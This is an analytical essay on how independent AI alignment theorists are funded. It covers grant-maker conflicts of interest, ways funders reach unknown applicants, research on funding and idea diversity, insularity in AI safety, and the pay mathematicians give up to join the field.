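A reference can be much stronger evidence than a polished application. Suppose one in five applicants would do good work, and a trusted researcher would recommend 80% of them and 20% of the others. Good applicants are then four times as likely to be recommended, so a recommendation raises the chance that an applicant is good from 20% to 50%. If good applicants are only 1.2 times as likely as others to submit a polished application, a polished application raises that chance to just 23%.

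A fund that requires a 40% chance of success would then accept the people with recommendations and reject everyone whom nobody can vouch for, including the one in five who would have done good work. Its managers would be shutting out strangers even though they were using their information sensibly and favouring nobody. To find the strangers who would do good work, the fund would have to accept a lower chance of success, pay for a short trial or spend more time on each application.

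### Friends, housemates and former colleagues

Habryka's draft policy required a manager to step aside from a decision if the applicant was close family or a romantic partner, either current or from a relationship that had ended within the past year. A manager could still vote on an application from a housemate or close friend if the fund disclosed the connection. Close friends were people who spent roughly four hours a month together in private or in a small group. Ordinary friendships didn't have to be disclosed.

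Several readers thought this was too lax. One argued that a manager with a conflict could share what they knew with the other managers and leave the vote to them. Another wanted different managers to research such applications from scratch, to avoid "an unfair bias towards funding people who are 'in the community'".

Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project to assess it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The whole team could spend at most an hour on each grant. If the expert didn't vote, the others would either follow the expert's opinion anyway, which would hide the conflict of interest without removing it, or turn down a good project. Habryka preferred to collect more outside references and keep the expert's vote.

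Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, also acknowledges that close ties to the groups it supports give its staff useful context as well as conflicts of interest. The Long-Term Future Fund had fewer people to notice a bad decision. By the time Bergal stepped down as chair, a single manager looked at most applications, and Bergal gave them a second look. In a comment on Bergal's *Reflections*, a former manager said they had decided not to return partly because the fund "moved money primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". This is one person's impression, though it comes from someone who had seen the applications.

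ACX Grants handled conflicts differently, bringing in an outside funder to help cover $50,000 grants to two of its own evaluators, one of them a personal friend of Alexander's. Alexander also listed "complicated conflicts of interest" among the reasons for rejecting some good ideas, so knowing the funder can hurt an applicant's chances too.

Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, both of MIRI, were two of the six judges for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main track in 2025. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.6 million for MIRI, of which only $46,000 came from their track. Nearly all the rest came from a separate track with three other judges. The announcement doesn't include whether Soares and Bourgon stepped aside, but it does at least show which panel recommended the money.

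### How have funders tried to reach strangers?

Bergal's largest change as chair was to let people apply to the Long-Term Future Fund at any time instead of in three rounds a year. Bergal thought this brought in projects that other funders never saw. *A qualitative case for LTFF* makes a similar argument, noting that some funders open only at set times or expect a long track record. Applications more than quadrupled between 2020 and the year to March 2023. The amount the fund gave away also grew sevenfold, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase in applications was due to the new system.

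The extra applications strained the part-time managers. The median wait for a decision was 29 days, but the average was 54 because some people waited far longer. An applicant who knew a manager could presumably ask about a delay.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on about 40 "speculators", who can each make quick grants from a budget that is typically $400,000. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* names 18 of them, including several who have worked on agent foundations, and gives email addresses for six. An applicant has to win a grant from one speculator to be sure of consideration in the next full round. This is good for unusual work, because only one speculator has to like the idea, but the fund describes speculators as "trusted individuals" chosen by Jaan Tallinn or one of its advisers.

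Speculators have a reason to look beyond their friends. Suppose one with a $200,000 budget gives away $50,000. At the end of the next round, the fund tops up the speculator's budget according to how highly the round's judges valued that grant. In the fund's example, the top-up is $99,000, which brings the budget to $249,000. If the judges had thought the grant worthless, the budget would have stayed at $150,000. Backing a friend's weak project therefore reduces a speculator's influence, unless the judges overrate the same friend.

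Established theorists have done well under this system. The 2025 round recommended $258,000 for Wentworth's research, $230,000 for David Lorell's and $202,000 for James Payor's, and speculators had already granted more than half of each amount. The fund can't pay an individual directly, so each needed a charity to receive the money. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site where Wentworth publishes most of his work, received the grants for Wentworth and Lorell. A newcomer has to find a willing charity before applying.

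Terri Clark, who runs a small company in rural Michigan, describes the same process in *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some*. Clark heard about the fund through a newsletter and had no contacts in effective altruism. Clark set up a company to apply, but an online bank refused it an account, and Clark filled in the template for charities before discovering that companies had a different one. But one of the fund's judges had publicly offered to read project descriptions. Clark accepted, learned that the description was too abstract, and rewrote it before the deadline. Clark was building software and hardware, not doing theory, but a theorist without a fiscal sponsor would meet some of the same obstacles.

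The fund says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Clark took this to mean that over 95% of applicants for speculation grants were successful, and concluded that the real filter was knowing the fund existed. But a speculation grant is the normal way into a round, so most evaluated applications will have one, however many applicants are turned down. If 1,000 people applied, 100 received speculation grants and judges added five others, 95% of the 105 evaluated would have had one, but only 10% of the applicants would. The fund doesn't publish the share of applicants who receive speculation grants, which a stranger to the funders would need to estimate their chances.

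### What changed in 2026?

When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it passed almost all its current applications to Lightcone Commons, provided the applicants had agreed to share them. Applicants can now reach many donors with one application, without an introduction to each. A screening team reads every application, but evaluators can ignore those outside their expertise and can also recommend people who never applied. These two rules save time, but they probably also help people whose names the evaluators recognise.

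Habryka chooses most of the evaluators, though donors can bring their own. He also managed grants at the Long-Term Future Fund and was a named evaluator of AI projects for ACX Grants in 2025. He helped design the speculation grants and is himself a speculator. A theorist whose work he admires therefore has a possible supporter at several funders. One whose work doesn't impress him can still find another backer, but the field is less varied than the list of funders suggests. A reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement expected many grantees to be friends and former colleagues of the grantmakers, and thought this inevitable in such a small field.

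EA Funds expects a meaningful share of the Transformative AI Fund's best grants to go to projects that its staff would not have known to ask for. The new fund has full-time staff, which a former manager had recommended for the old Long-Term Future Fund. That manager thought the old fund had recruited from too narrow a circle, and that people with more time and less expertise could do the job well. Caleb Parikh, the old fund's last head, disagreed about expertise, arguing that full-time grant-makers rarely understand any area deeply enough to back an overlooked or "low status" idea.

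A full-time grantmaker who is new to the field is less likely to be friends with a theorist who applies and more likely to reply on time, but may not be able to tell a promising approach to corrigibility from a confused one. They would need to ask an expert, and most of the experts know each other.

### What have other research funders found?

Winning an early grant makes it easier to win later ones. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared recent PhDs who had narrowly won a Dutch research grant with others who had narrowly missed one. The two groups had almost the same review scores, so they should have been about equally good. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding, a difference of about €180,000. Bol and colleagues found no sign that this was because the winners had achieved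 more with the first grant. Part of the gap arose because those who missed the first grant applied less often afterwards.

A narrow rejection could matter even more to an independent theorist, who may be left with no income. After the Long-Term Future Fund turned them down, Steven Byrnes got money from another funder and Richard Möhn left the field. These two cases can't show that luck decided either career. But if getting a first grant depends partly on who can vouch for the applicant, the Dutch result suggests that the advantage will last well beyond that grant.

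Closeness between reviewers and applicants can improve funding decisions as well as bias them. Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied the US National Institutes of Health, where panels of scientists score applications. Li counted reviewers as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's earlier work. Because permanent panel members have more influence than temporary ones, Li could measure the effect of having an influential close reviewer. Close reviewers favoured work in their own area, but they were also better at telling good proposals from bad. On balance, their knowledge improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them.

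Li's finding supports Habryka's reluctance to exclude the one manager who understands a proposal. It doesn't support letting housemates vote, since Li measured closeness of research interests, not friendship. At the health institutes, a panel can also outvote a biased member, while at the Long-Term Future Fund one manager often did the entire investigation.

Citation counts offer one way to tell favouritism from good judgement in academic journals. *Towards a Sociology of Sociology* (Cook 2026) cites an estimate that 43% of the articles in four leading economics journals between 2000 and 2006 had an author connected to an editor. If editors were doing favours, those articles should be cited less than the rest. Some economists argue instead that connections help editors find important papers. In sociology's top journals, Cook found that graduates of prestigious PhD programmes published more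 than their share but received fewer citations, which suggests that they were held to a lower standard. A funder could similarly compare the later work of grantees it knew with that of grantees it didn't. But with only a few dozen theorists, the comparison would detect only a very large difference, and citations are a poor guide to theory that may take ten years to matter.

Hiding applicants' names is another option. Richard Nakamura and colleagues (2021) had reviewers score 1,200 applications to the National Institutes of Health with and without identifying details. White applicants scored higher than Black applicants when reviewers saw the details, and removing them cut the gap by about half. White applicants' scores fell while Black applicants' scores stayed the same, which could mean that reputation had been raising white applicants' scores. Reviewers could still sometimes guess who had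 written a proposal.

Reviewers would guess the applicant's identity far more often in agent foundations, where a few lines about natural abstractions or tiling agents may be enough to identify the author. Anonymous review would also exclude references and online writing, so applicants would have to rely on a clear application, which Wentworth considered rare. A fund could get some of the benefit of anonymity by having managers score the research plan before they look at the name and references.

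A lottery removes personal ties from the final choice. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses one for its Explorer Grants. A panel checks that each proposal is workable and could change its field, then the council draws the winners at random. When Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants, 63% of respondents found this acceptable and 25% did not. An alignment fund with 30 plausible proposals from strangers and enough money for ten could use a draw to give each a one-in-three chance. A lottery makes most sense for borderline cases, where fund managers find it hardest to judge merit and are most likely to favour a name they know.

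## Does the filter narrow the range of ideas?

A field can lose people without losing ideas if those who remain would have thought of the same things. The argument that short grants narrow alignment theory therefore depends on people taking their approaches from their training and experience. If they do, some approaches never reach the field, because short grants and long waits keep out some kinds of people, such as sole earners, people without savings and people the funders don't know. This would matter because the field has no agreed methods and so needs people to try many approaches.

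Wentworth argues in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that the field needs new ways of framing its problems because the existing ones aren't good enough. He compares alignment to optics before Newton and quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that each writer on optics had to rebuild the subject from its foundations because there were no standard methods or phenomena to start from.

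Wentworth advises newcomers to use whatever knowledge they have that others in the field lack. His own work draws on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. Someone who knows programming and some machine learning, and reads the same blogs as everyone else, may well find that others have already had their idea. Knowledge as broad as Wentworth's usually takes years to build, though he had it at 29.

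Some researchers doubt that alignment needs more theories. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts published by the research organisation FAR.AI, nine thought the field had relied too much on certain theoretical arguments. One interviewee, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, expected current theory-only projects, including Wentworth's, to do no better than past ones. A wider range of theories is worth little if no theory of this kind can help, but if the past ones failed because they were too alike, that is a reason to look for different ones.

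### How likely is an approach to go missing?

Suppose that 2% of young entrants and 10% of mid-career entrants would bring a particular useful approach, perhaps one from control engineering. If a field has fifty young grantees who think independently, the chance that at least one of them brings it is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If ten of the fifty are in mid-career, the chance is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ × 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 84%.

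To reach 84% with young people alone, the field would need about 92 of them. The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Fifty young grantees | Forty young, ten mid-career |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 64% | 84% |
| Only 4% of mid-career entrants bring the approach | 64% | 70% |
| The field is three times as large | 95% | Over 99% |
| The approach needs two people to survive | 26% | 55% |
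| Five young grantees have only as many separate ideas as two strangers would | 33% | 75% |

The result depends mostly on the assumption that mid-career people are five times as likely to bring the approach. Nobody seems to have measured this for any approach in alignment theory. If the rates are equal, replacing young people with older ones makes no difference. In a large field the gap almost closes, because somebody will probably think of the approach anyway. But alignment theory is small, and many of its members read the same essays and talk to one another, so the last row may be more accurate than the first.

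Some approaches will be more common among the young. Suppose 10% of young entrants and 2% of mid-career entrants would bring a particular approach. The chance that at least one grantee brings it is 99.5% in a group of 50 young grantees, and 98.8% in a group of 40 young and 10 mid-career grantees. A field with plenty of young people therefore loses very little variety by replacing a few of them with mid-career entrants, and could gain a lot.

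The calculation also leaves out ideas that arrive without people from other fields. A 24-year-old can learn economics from a textbook, and a theorist can ask an economist for help. The experience of having seen a method fail is harder to get from a book, and so is the habit of noticing that a problem in one field is an old problem in another.

### Do mixed groups solve problems better?

The best-known mathematical argument for mixed groups starts with a simulation. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver had an ordered list of three step sizes between 1 and 12, and moved clockwise whenever one of those steps led to a higher value. In a group, one solver searched until stuck, the next carried on from there, and so on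 until nobody could find a higher value.

The ten solvers with the best individual scores averaged 92.56 as a group, while ten chosen at random averaged 94.53. The best solvers had similar lists of steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. Take a set of possible solutions, of which one, x*, is the best. A solver who starts at x stops at φ(x), which is never worse than x. Assume that:

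- no solver reaches x* from every starting point
- at every point other than x*, at least one solver can find an improvement
- one solver has a better average result than any other.

Then, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N₁ smaller than N, such that N₁ solvers drawn at random do better together than the best N₁ out of N.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem isn't advice on hiring, although it sounds like it. The theorem allows unlimited copies of each solver. Suppose there are six types, and someone picks fifty solvers by rolling a die. The fifty will almost certainly include all six types, which together always find the best solution. If the person instead rolls the die 10,000 times and keeps the fifty best solvers, they will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best type, and will get stuck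 exactly where one copy would. Thompson concluded that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. A funder can't hire fifty copies of one theorist, so the theorem doesn't help it decide which fifty applicants to choose.

Thompson also reproduced the simulation, but thought it showed the benefits of randomness. Groups built to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, report that later work answered this by finding diverse groups that regularly beat random ones. In their version, with groups of nine, the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

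Grim and colleagues objected instead that the model's "best" solvers are really the luckiest, because when every point has an unrelated random value, doing well on one problem gives no advantage on the next. When they changed the model so that neighbouring points had similar values and skill carried over between problems, groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) goes further and proves, under different assumptions, an opposite theorem that ability trumps diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes more cautiously that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

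In alignment theory, skill at proving things surely carries over from one problem to the next, but skill at choosing how to frame a problem may carry over much less, since nobody knows yet which framings work. So variety is probably more useful in deciding what to prove than in proving it.

The field can also benefit from a wider range of people even if ability always matters more than diversity. Hong and Page compare a more able group with a more varied one, but turning down a grant because of a mortgage doesn't make someone a worse mathematician. Removing that financial obstacle could make the field both more able and more varied.

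### How can a group give up on a good idea too early?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how long scientists keep trying different methods. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) describes his models as among the earliest and most influential on how communication affects a research community. In one of them, scientists choose between two methods with unknown rates of success. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better, then revises their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. A run of bad luck can make the better method look worse to everyone. They then all stop using it, so no new evidence about it can correct the mistake.

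Groups with fewer links between members make this mistake less often, because bad luck in one part of the group doesn't discourage everyone, but they take longer to agree. The variety also has to be temporary, since a group whose members never change their minds won't settle on the better method either.

Zollman's historical example is the stomach ulcer. A 1954 study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach. On the usual account, researchers then neglected the bacterial explanation for decades, though it was right. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) dispute that account in *Rethinking the History of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, arguing that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial explanation before the study appeared.

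*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* argues that poor communication helps only when the problem is hard, and that it makes learning much slower. Alignment theory is hard and has few researchers, so they may agree too soon. But they rarely get the clear successes and failures that the simulated scientists in Zollman's model learn from. A theorist may work for two years without finding out whether an approach is wrong or just unfinished.

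The scientists in Zollman's model only have to hold different beliefs for long enough. They don't have to be different kinds of people, and could all be 24 and childless. So the model supports funding several approaches for several years more than it supports funding people of several ages.

### Do age, class or parenthood predict different ideas?

Hong and Page wrote only about differences in how people represent problems and search for solutions. They thought it plausible that age, race and gender influence these, but didn't test this. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people draw unjustified conclusions when they mix up meanings of "diversity". An argument about different methods doesn't automatically apply to people of different ages.

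The strongest evidence that a scientist's background affects their ideas concerns gender and race. Bas Hofstra and colleagues (2020) studied nearly everyone who earned an American doctorate from 1977 to 2015, about 1.2 million people according to *Harassment as a consequence and cause of inequality in academia*. They used software to find the topics in each thesis, and counted a link between two topics as new when a thesis was the first to connect them. They also measured how often later work used the link.

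According to the summary in *Why so Few, Still?*, women and people of colour made more new links between concepts, but other researchers took up those links less often. The odds of getting a faculty job were also lower, by about 5% for women and by 25% for people from underrepresented minorities. The gap was wider among people whose work had more impact.

A new link between topics isn't necessarily a good idea, and findings about theses in fields like chemistry may not apply to theories of corrigibility. But the lower uptake suggests that the worked example may be too optimistic, because it assumed that the field benefits whenever somebody brings an approach. If other theorists ignore half of the mid-career people who bring it, the 84% falls to 73%. Recruiting different people will achieve less if readers and funders pay attention mainly to those they already know.

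*Intersectional inequalities in science* used millions of papers to show that scientists' race and gender are strongly related to the topics they study. This might happen in medicine or sociology because people often study problems they have met in their own lives, but it is less obvious why it would happen in work on idealised agents.

The best evidence on class is Abramitzky and colleagues' study of childhood census records, which found that academics from poorer families introduced more new scientific concepts but got less recognition for them. A father's occupation helped predict his child's academic field, so class may influence ideas partly through what people choose to study.

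The evidence on age is less favourable to older entrants. Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya's *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (2019) found that younger researchers in biomedicine were more likely to build on recent ideas. The papers most likely to do so had a young first author and a more experienced last author, usually the senior member of the team. This suggests a benefit to pairing younger and more experienced researchers, which independent theorists on separate grants may find hard to arrange. Wentworth hopes experienced people will import old ideas from other fields, which is different from building on recent ones.

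Nobody seems to have tested whether parents have different theoretical ideas from people without children. Watching a child develop values might change how a parent thinks about the way an agent comes to have them, but this is speculation. The number of able people who have children is a much stronger reason to make grants workable for parents.

Different approaches are more likely to come from a person's field of study than from any of these. Wentworth's examples are all fields of study, and a 26-year-old who knows category theory may bring more new ideas than a 45-year-old programmer who has read LessWrong for fifteen years. "Mid-career" in the worked example therefore stands mainly for years spent learning another field. If that is right, a funder could recover some of the missing approaches by recruiting young people from unusual fields, though not the ones that take fifteen years of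 practice to learn.

One way to check would be to compare theorists who entered alignment from the same discipline at different ages. If their research topics differ no more than those of theorists who entered at the same age, then age matters mostly because it gives people time to learn a second field.

### Does a one-year grant change what people try?

Short grants could narrow the range of ideas even if they kept nobody out. A theorist who must show results within eight months has a reason to choose a problem that is likely to produce them in that time.

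In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied the effect of longer and more forgiving funding in the life sciences. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funded scientists rather than projects. Its terms lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and scientists who weren't renewed got two more years of declining support. Ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health typically lasted about three years, paid for a particular project and stopped if they weren't renewed.

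The study followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s and compared them with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison group to resemble the institute's scientists as they were before their appointment, then compared how each group's output changed. The institute's scientists published 39% more papers than expected, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. The topics of their papers changed too, which suggests that they used the freedom to try something new.

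The study can't show that the length of the funding caused this. The institute's scientists also had more freedom, money and prestige, and the institute may have been good at spotting people who were about to do their best work. Everyone in the study was an established biologist with a laboratory. Even the shorter grants were about three times as long as a typical grant to an independent theorist, so applying the result to one-year grants extrapolates well beyond the data.

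An example shows when longer grants would help theorists. Suppose 100 projects each need three years, and 20 would succeed if allowed to finish. A funder can commit for three years, or pay for one year at a time and renew half the projects at each review.

| Funding | Years paid for | Successes | Successes per 100 years paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year grants | 300 | 20 | 6.7 |
| One-year grants, funder can't tell which projects are promising | 175 | 5 | 2.9 |
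| One-year grants, funder can partly tell | 179 | 16 | 9.1 |

In the last row, the funder renews 90% of the projects that would succeed and 40% of the rest. Annual reviews then save enough money on bad projects to make up for the good ones they end. If the funder is guessing, annual reviews end three-quarters of the projects that would have succeeded. The choice depends on how well a funder can judge unfinished theory. Adam Gleave was uneasy that Joe Collman had promising ideas but few finished results, which suggests that this is difficult.

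Short terms can also help unusual people get started. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, hired researchers for two or three years at a time so that it could take a chance on someone and let them go if the hire didn't work out. A funder who had to commit for ten years would probably choose safer people.

### What do people in AI safety say about insularity?

Eight of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 thought the field was too insular. Four thought its members deferred too much to a few leaders, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom. These figures are minimums, because the interviewer didn't ask everyone about insularity and counted only those who raised it. The sample also isn't representative, because the interviewer looked for people with varied opinions and found nobody from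 MIRI who was available.

The complaints were mostly about missing disciplines and institutions. Two people wanted more contact with academia, and two said the field's many computer scientists and mathematicians undervalued other subjects. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, for example, argued that researchers who talk about "human values" as a fixed list would think differently if they consulted social scientists, who see norms as a product of how people interact. The published summary of the complaints doesn't mention a shortage of parents or of people from poor families.

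Celia Ford argued in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that funders, researchers and companies are so closely connected that research concentrates in a few areas instead of spreading across many. Her example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how trained AI systems compute their answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Mechanistic interpretability is experimental, so it is only an analogy for theoretical work, but a theorist who depends on a handful of donors could feel similar pressure to work on the topics they favor.

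According to the article, researchers outside universities gave David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, several reasons for not publishing in the usual academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for Dovetail, told Ford it was much easier to take on someone he already knew. These habits make people with unfamiliar approaches less likely to get a hearing.

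Some readers of the article disagreed. One said the criticism was a few years out of date, since programmes now recruit well beyond effective altruism, and called the variety of research agendas "truly astounding". The same reader doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Academic teams do not always produce original work. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* cites evidence that international teams produce more conventional research than others, although their research is cited more.

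### Could the filter make ideas more varied?

People who live on their own money can work on problems that no funder likes. Charles Darwin lived on family money and could spend decades on one theory without having to renew a grant. A reader of Transformer wrote that AI safety researchers who can't pay for their own research have to fit their vision to what someone else will fund. If short grants drive out people who need steady pay but not those who fund themselves, a larger share of the remaining theorists will be free to work on whatever they choose.

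The field gains ideas only if people start unusual work that they would otherwise have given up for a better-paid grant with conditions attached. It doesn't gain any if the number of self-funded theorists stays the same while others leave. There may be very few such people, and they probably have a lot in common, such as a past career in technology. The reader advised combining several sources of income, perhaps including a job unrelated to the research, so that no single funder can dictate the work. This takes time but requires far less wealth.

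Independence may increase the variety of ideas more than wealth does. Wentworth points out that an independent researcher isn't committed to the strategy of a senior colleague or an organisation. When MIRI's leaders lost confidence in agent foundations, they ended salaried work on several lines of research at once. As independents, the same researchers could each look for a different backer. Grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund have worked on natural abstractions, decision theory, corrigibility and the mathematics of learning, a wider range than one employer would probably support.

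However, Wentworth also quotes Adam Shimi's observation that most people who try to go where nobody has gone end up in the most obvious direction, which everyone else has tried too. Independent theorists who share a background may therefore choose similar directions even when they are free to choose any. A salaried group that hired a biologist, an economist and a logician could have more varied ideas than three self-employed people who all learned the subject from the same website.

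## How much mathematical talent does the field lose?

People who can prove hard theorems about idealised agents can usually find other work. To a single American, a $60,000 grant is worth about as much as a $50,000 salary with health insurance, so a grant has to be roughly 20% larger than a salary to match it. The table applies that rule to a mathematician's main alternatives in the United States.

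| Position | Yearly pay | Grant that would match it |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time lecturer, eight courses | $32,000 | $38,000 |
| Doctoral student on a national fellowship | $37,000 | $44,000 |
| New postdoc | $62,000 | $75,000 |
| Tenure-track mathematician (illustrative) | $90,000 | $108,000 |
| New researcher at a trading firm | $300,000 plus bonus | $360,000 or more |
| Researcher at an AI company | Over $400,000 | Over $480,000 |

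The National Science Foundation pays its graduate fellows $37,000 a year. The postdoc figure is the 2025 starting salary on the National Institutes of Health's pay scale, which many universities follow. Adjunct (part-time) lecturers earn roughly $4,000 a course. Jane Street, a trading firm, has advertised base pay of about $300,000 for new quantitative researchers. The AI company figure is Caleb Parikh's estimate of what some of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees could earn, so it is closer to a ceiling than a typical offer for a pure mathematician.

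### Would postgraduates and adjuncts earn more?

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth claimed that a postgraduate or adjunct who could do good alignment research would probably earn more as an independent researcher. The table supports this for doctoral students and adjuncts while the grant lasts. A new postdoc would earn about $12,000 a year less on a $60,000 grant, but more on the roughly $90,000 that Wentworth expected to make in 2021.

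Gaps between grants lower a researcher's effective pay. If four unpaid months follow a twelve-month grant, the equivalent of a $50,000 salary has to last 16 months, which works out to $37,500 a year, almost exactly a doctoral stipend. The median theory grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2023 report was $30,000, and most of those grants lasted six months. A six-month grant of that size followed by the same gap is worth about $30,000 a year, which is less than a doctoral student gets and close to what an adjunct earns.

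Wentworth was probably right about people who won grants as large and regular as his. His claim was weaker for the typical theorist, and it has weakened further since funders began turning down more applicants. Unlike an independent theorist, a doctoral student also finishes with a degree.

### Pay, security, status or doubt?

Pay is the main obstacle for someone with an offer from a trading firm, who would give up about $250,000 a year. A three-year grant without higher annual pay would make little difference to them. AI companies also compete for these people. In *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*, the blogger xquant put OpenAI among the four companies that had recruited the most gold medallists. This is one person's count, but OpenAI was by far the newest of the four.

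A tenured mathematician has more to fear from losing a permanent job than from a year of lower pay. Suppose they earn $100,000, have 25 years left to work, and face a 50% chance that resigning will leave them in a $70,000 job for the rest of their career. The expected loss is

0.5 × $30,000 × 25 = $375,000,

or more than six times the whole grant. Doubling the grant would cover only a small part of that. Unpaid leave from the university would remove nearly all of it, because the mathematician could go back.

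Status matters most to people who hope to return to a university. A good post on LessWrong can attract readers and funders within the field, but a hiring committee in a mathematics department may give it no weight. A postdoc who spends two years writing such posts could find it harder to get another academic job, even if the research is excellent.

Other mathematicians may doubt that the problems are good ones. The field's lack of agreed methods appeals to people who like to start from nothing, but a mathematician who enjoys precise questions could reasonably stay away at any salary. Some people within AI safety have similar doubts, including several experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*.

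Nobody seems to have surveyed mathematicians about which of these reasons keeps them out of the field. The main reason probably varies by career. It is likely to be pay for those with offers from industry, and security and status for those in universities. Poorly paid adjuncts have the least to lose financially, so they probably stay out because they doubt the field or don't know about it. It would help to know how many people apply when they can keep their salary and title.

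### Grants for people who keep their jobs

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project comes close to such an offer. It pays researchers through their employers, so a professor can buy time away from teaching or hire a postdoc without resigning. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, universities, non-profits and companies could apply, and AISI welcomed people who were only beginning to explore the subject. Grants typically ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI recommended that most projects last 6 to 24 months.

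The first round received about 800 applications in six weeks in the summer of 2025, while the Long-Term Future Fund took eleven months to receive a similar number in 2023–24. Interest was widespread, with each institution sending fewer than two applications on average. This suggests that many researchers will consider alignment if they can keep their jobs, but the grants were also much larger, which may explain the difference. The average grant is £450,000 if the 60 winning projects share the full £27 million, though that may pay for a whole team and its computing.

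Money may have limited the number of winners. In November 2025 Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, appealed to other funders, writing that about 100 proposals were very promising but that the programme was £13–17 million short. It raised another £12 million, but 41 shortlisted proposals still went unfunded. Reviewers may have found faults in some of these, so they can't all count as talent lost for lack of money.

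AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment. According to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, the list of research areas ran from the most theoretical to the most empirical, beginning with information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, and economic and game theory.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists mathematics among the winners' fields but gives no count of theory projects or mathematicians. Some projects are clearly theoretical. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and will work with John Duchi and Ramesh Johari on what data an AI system needs to learn people's honest preferences. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply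 the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI. All five are established professors in engineering, statistics or economics, so the programme has brought in theorists from other fields, but it is less clear whether it has brought in many pure mathematicians.

The programme suits independent theorists less well. The lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, which rules out most doctoral students. AISI did invite independent researchers to apply, and said it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive the money. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after reports on agreed milestones. Unlike a university, a small host with little cash might have to make the theorist wait for the money.

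AISI also asks for "clear, tangible outputs". A theorist can promise a paper, but not that two years of searching will turn up the right definition of corrigibility. The budget can't pay for training, and AISI warned that it was less likely to approve career changers without evidence of relevant past work. The Alignment Project is therefore a better route for a professor of probability than for a 30-year-old who has left a software job to learn agent foundations.

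The programme may not be a regular route for anyone. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### What happened to equally good Olympiad contestants?

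The International Mathematical Olympiad offers unusually good evidence on lost mathematical talent. School students from around the world attempt the same six problems, scored out of 42, so their results can be compared across countries. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 by matching them to a database of mathematics PhDs and to records of publications and citations up to 2015.

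Olympiad scores predicted later work surprisingly well. The average contestant scored 16, with a standard deviation of 11. Each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics PhD and 4.3% more citations, so a score 11 points higher was associated with about 59% more citations. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with a PhD from a top-ten programme. Only about nine contestants (0.2%) won one, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But if ability varies this much even among Olympiad contestants, a field can't always replace a lost mathematician with an equally able one.

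Agarwal and Gaule then compared contestants who had the same score but came from richer or poorer countries. Their model was

outcome = β₁ × score + β₂ × country's income group + year effect + error.

Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to do a mathematics PhD than those from high-income countries, a large gap given that only 22% of all contestants did one. They also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. The gaps for contestants from middle-income countries were smaller.

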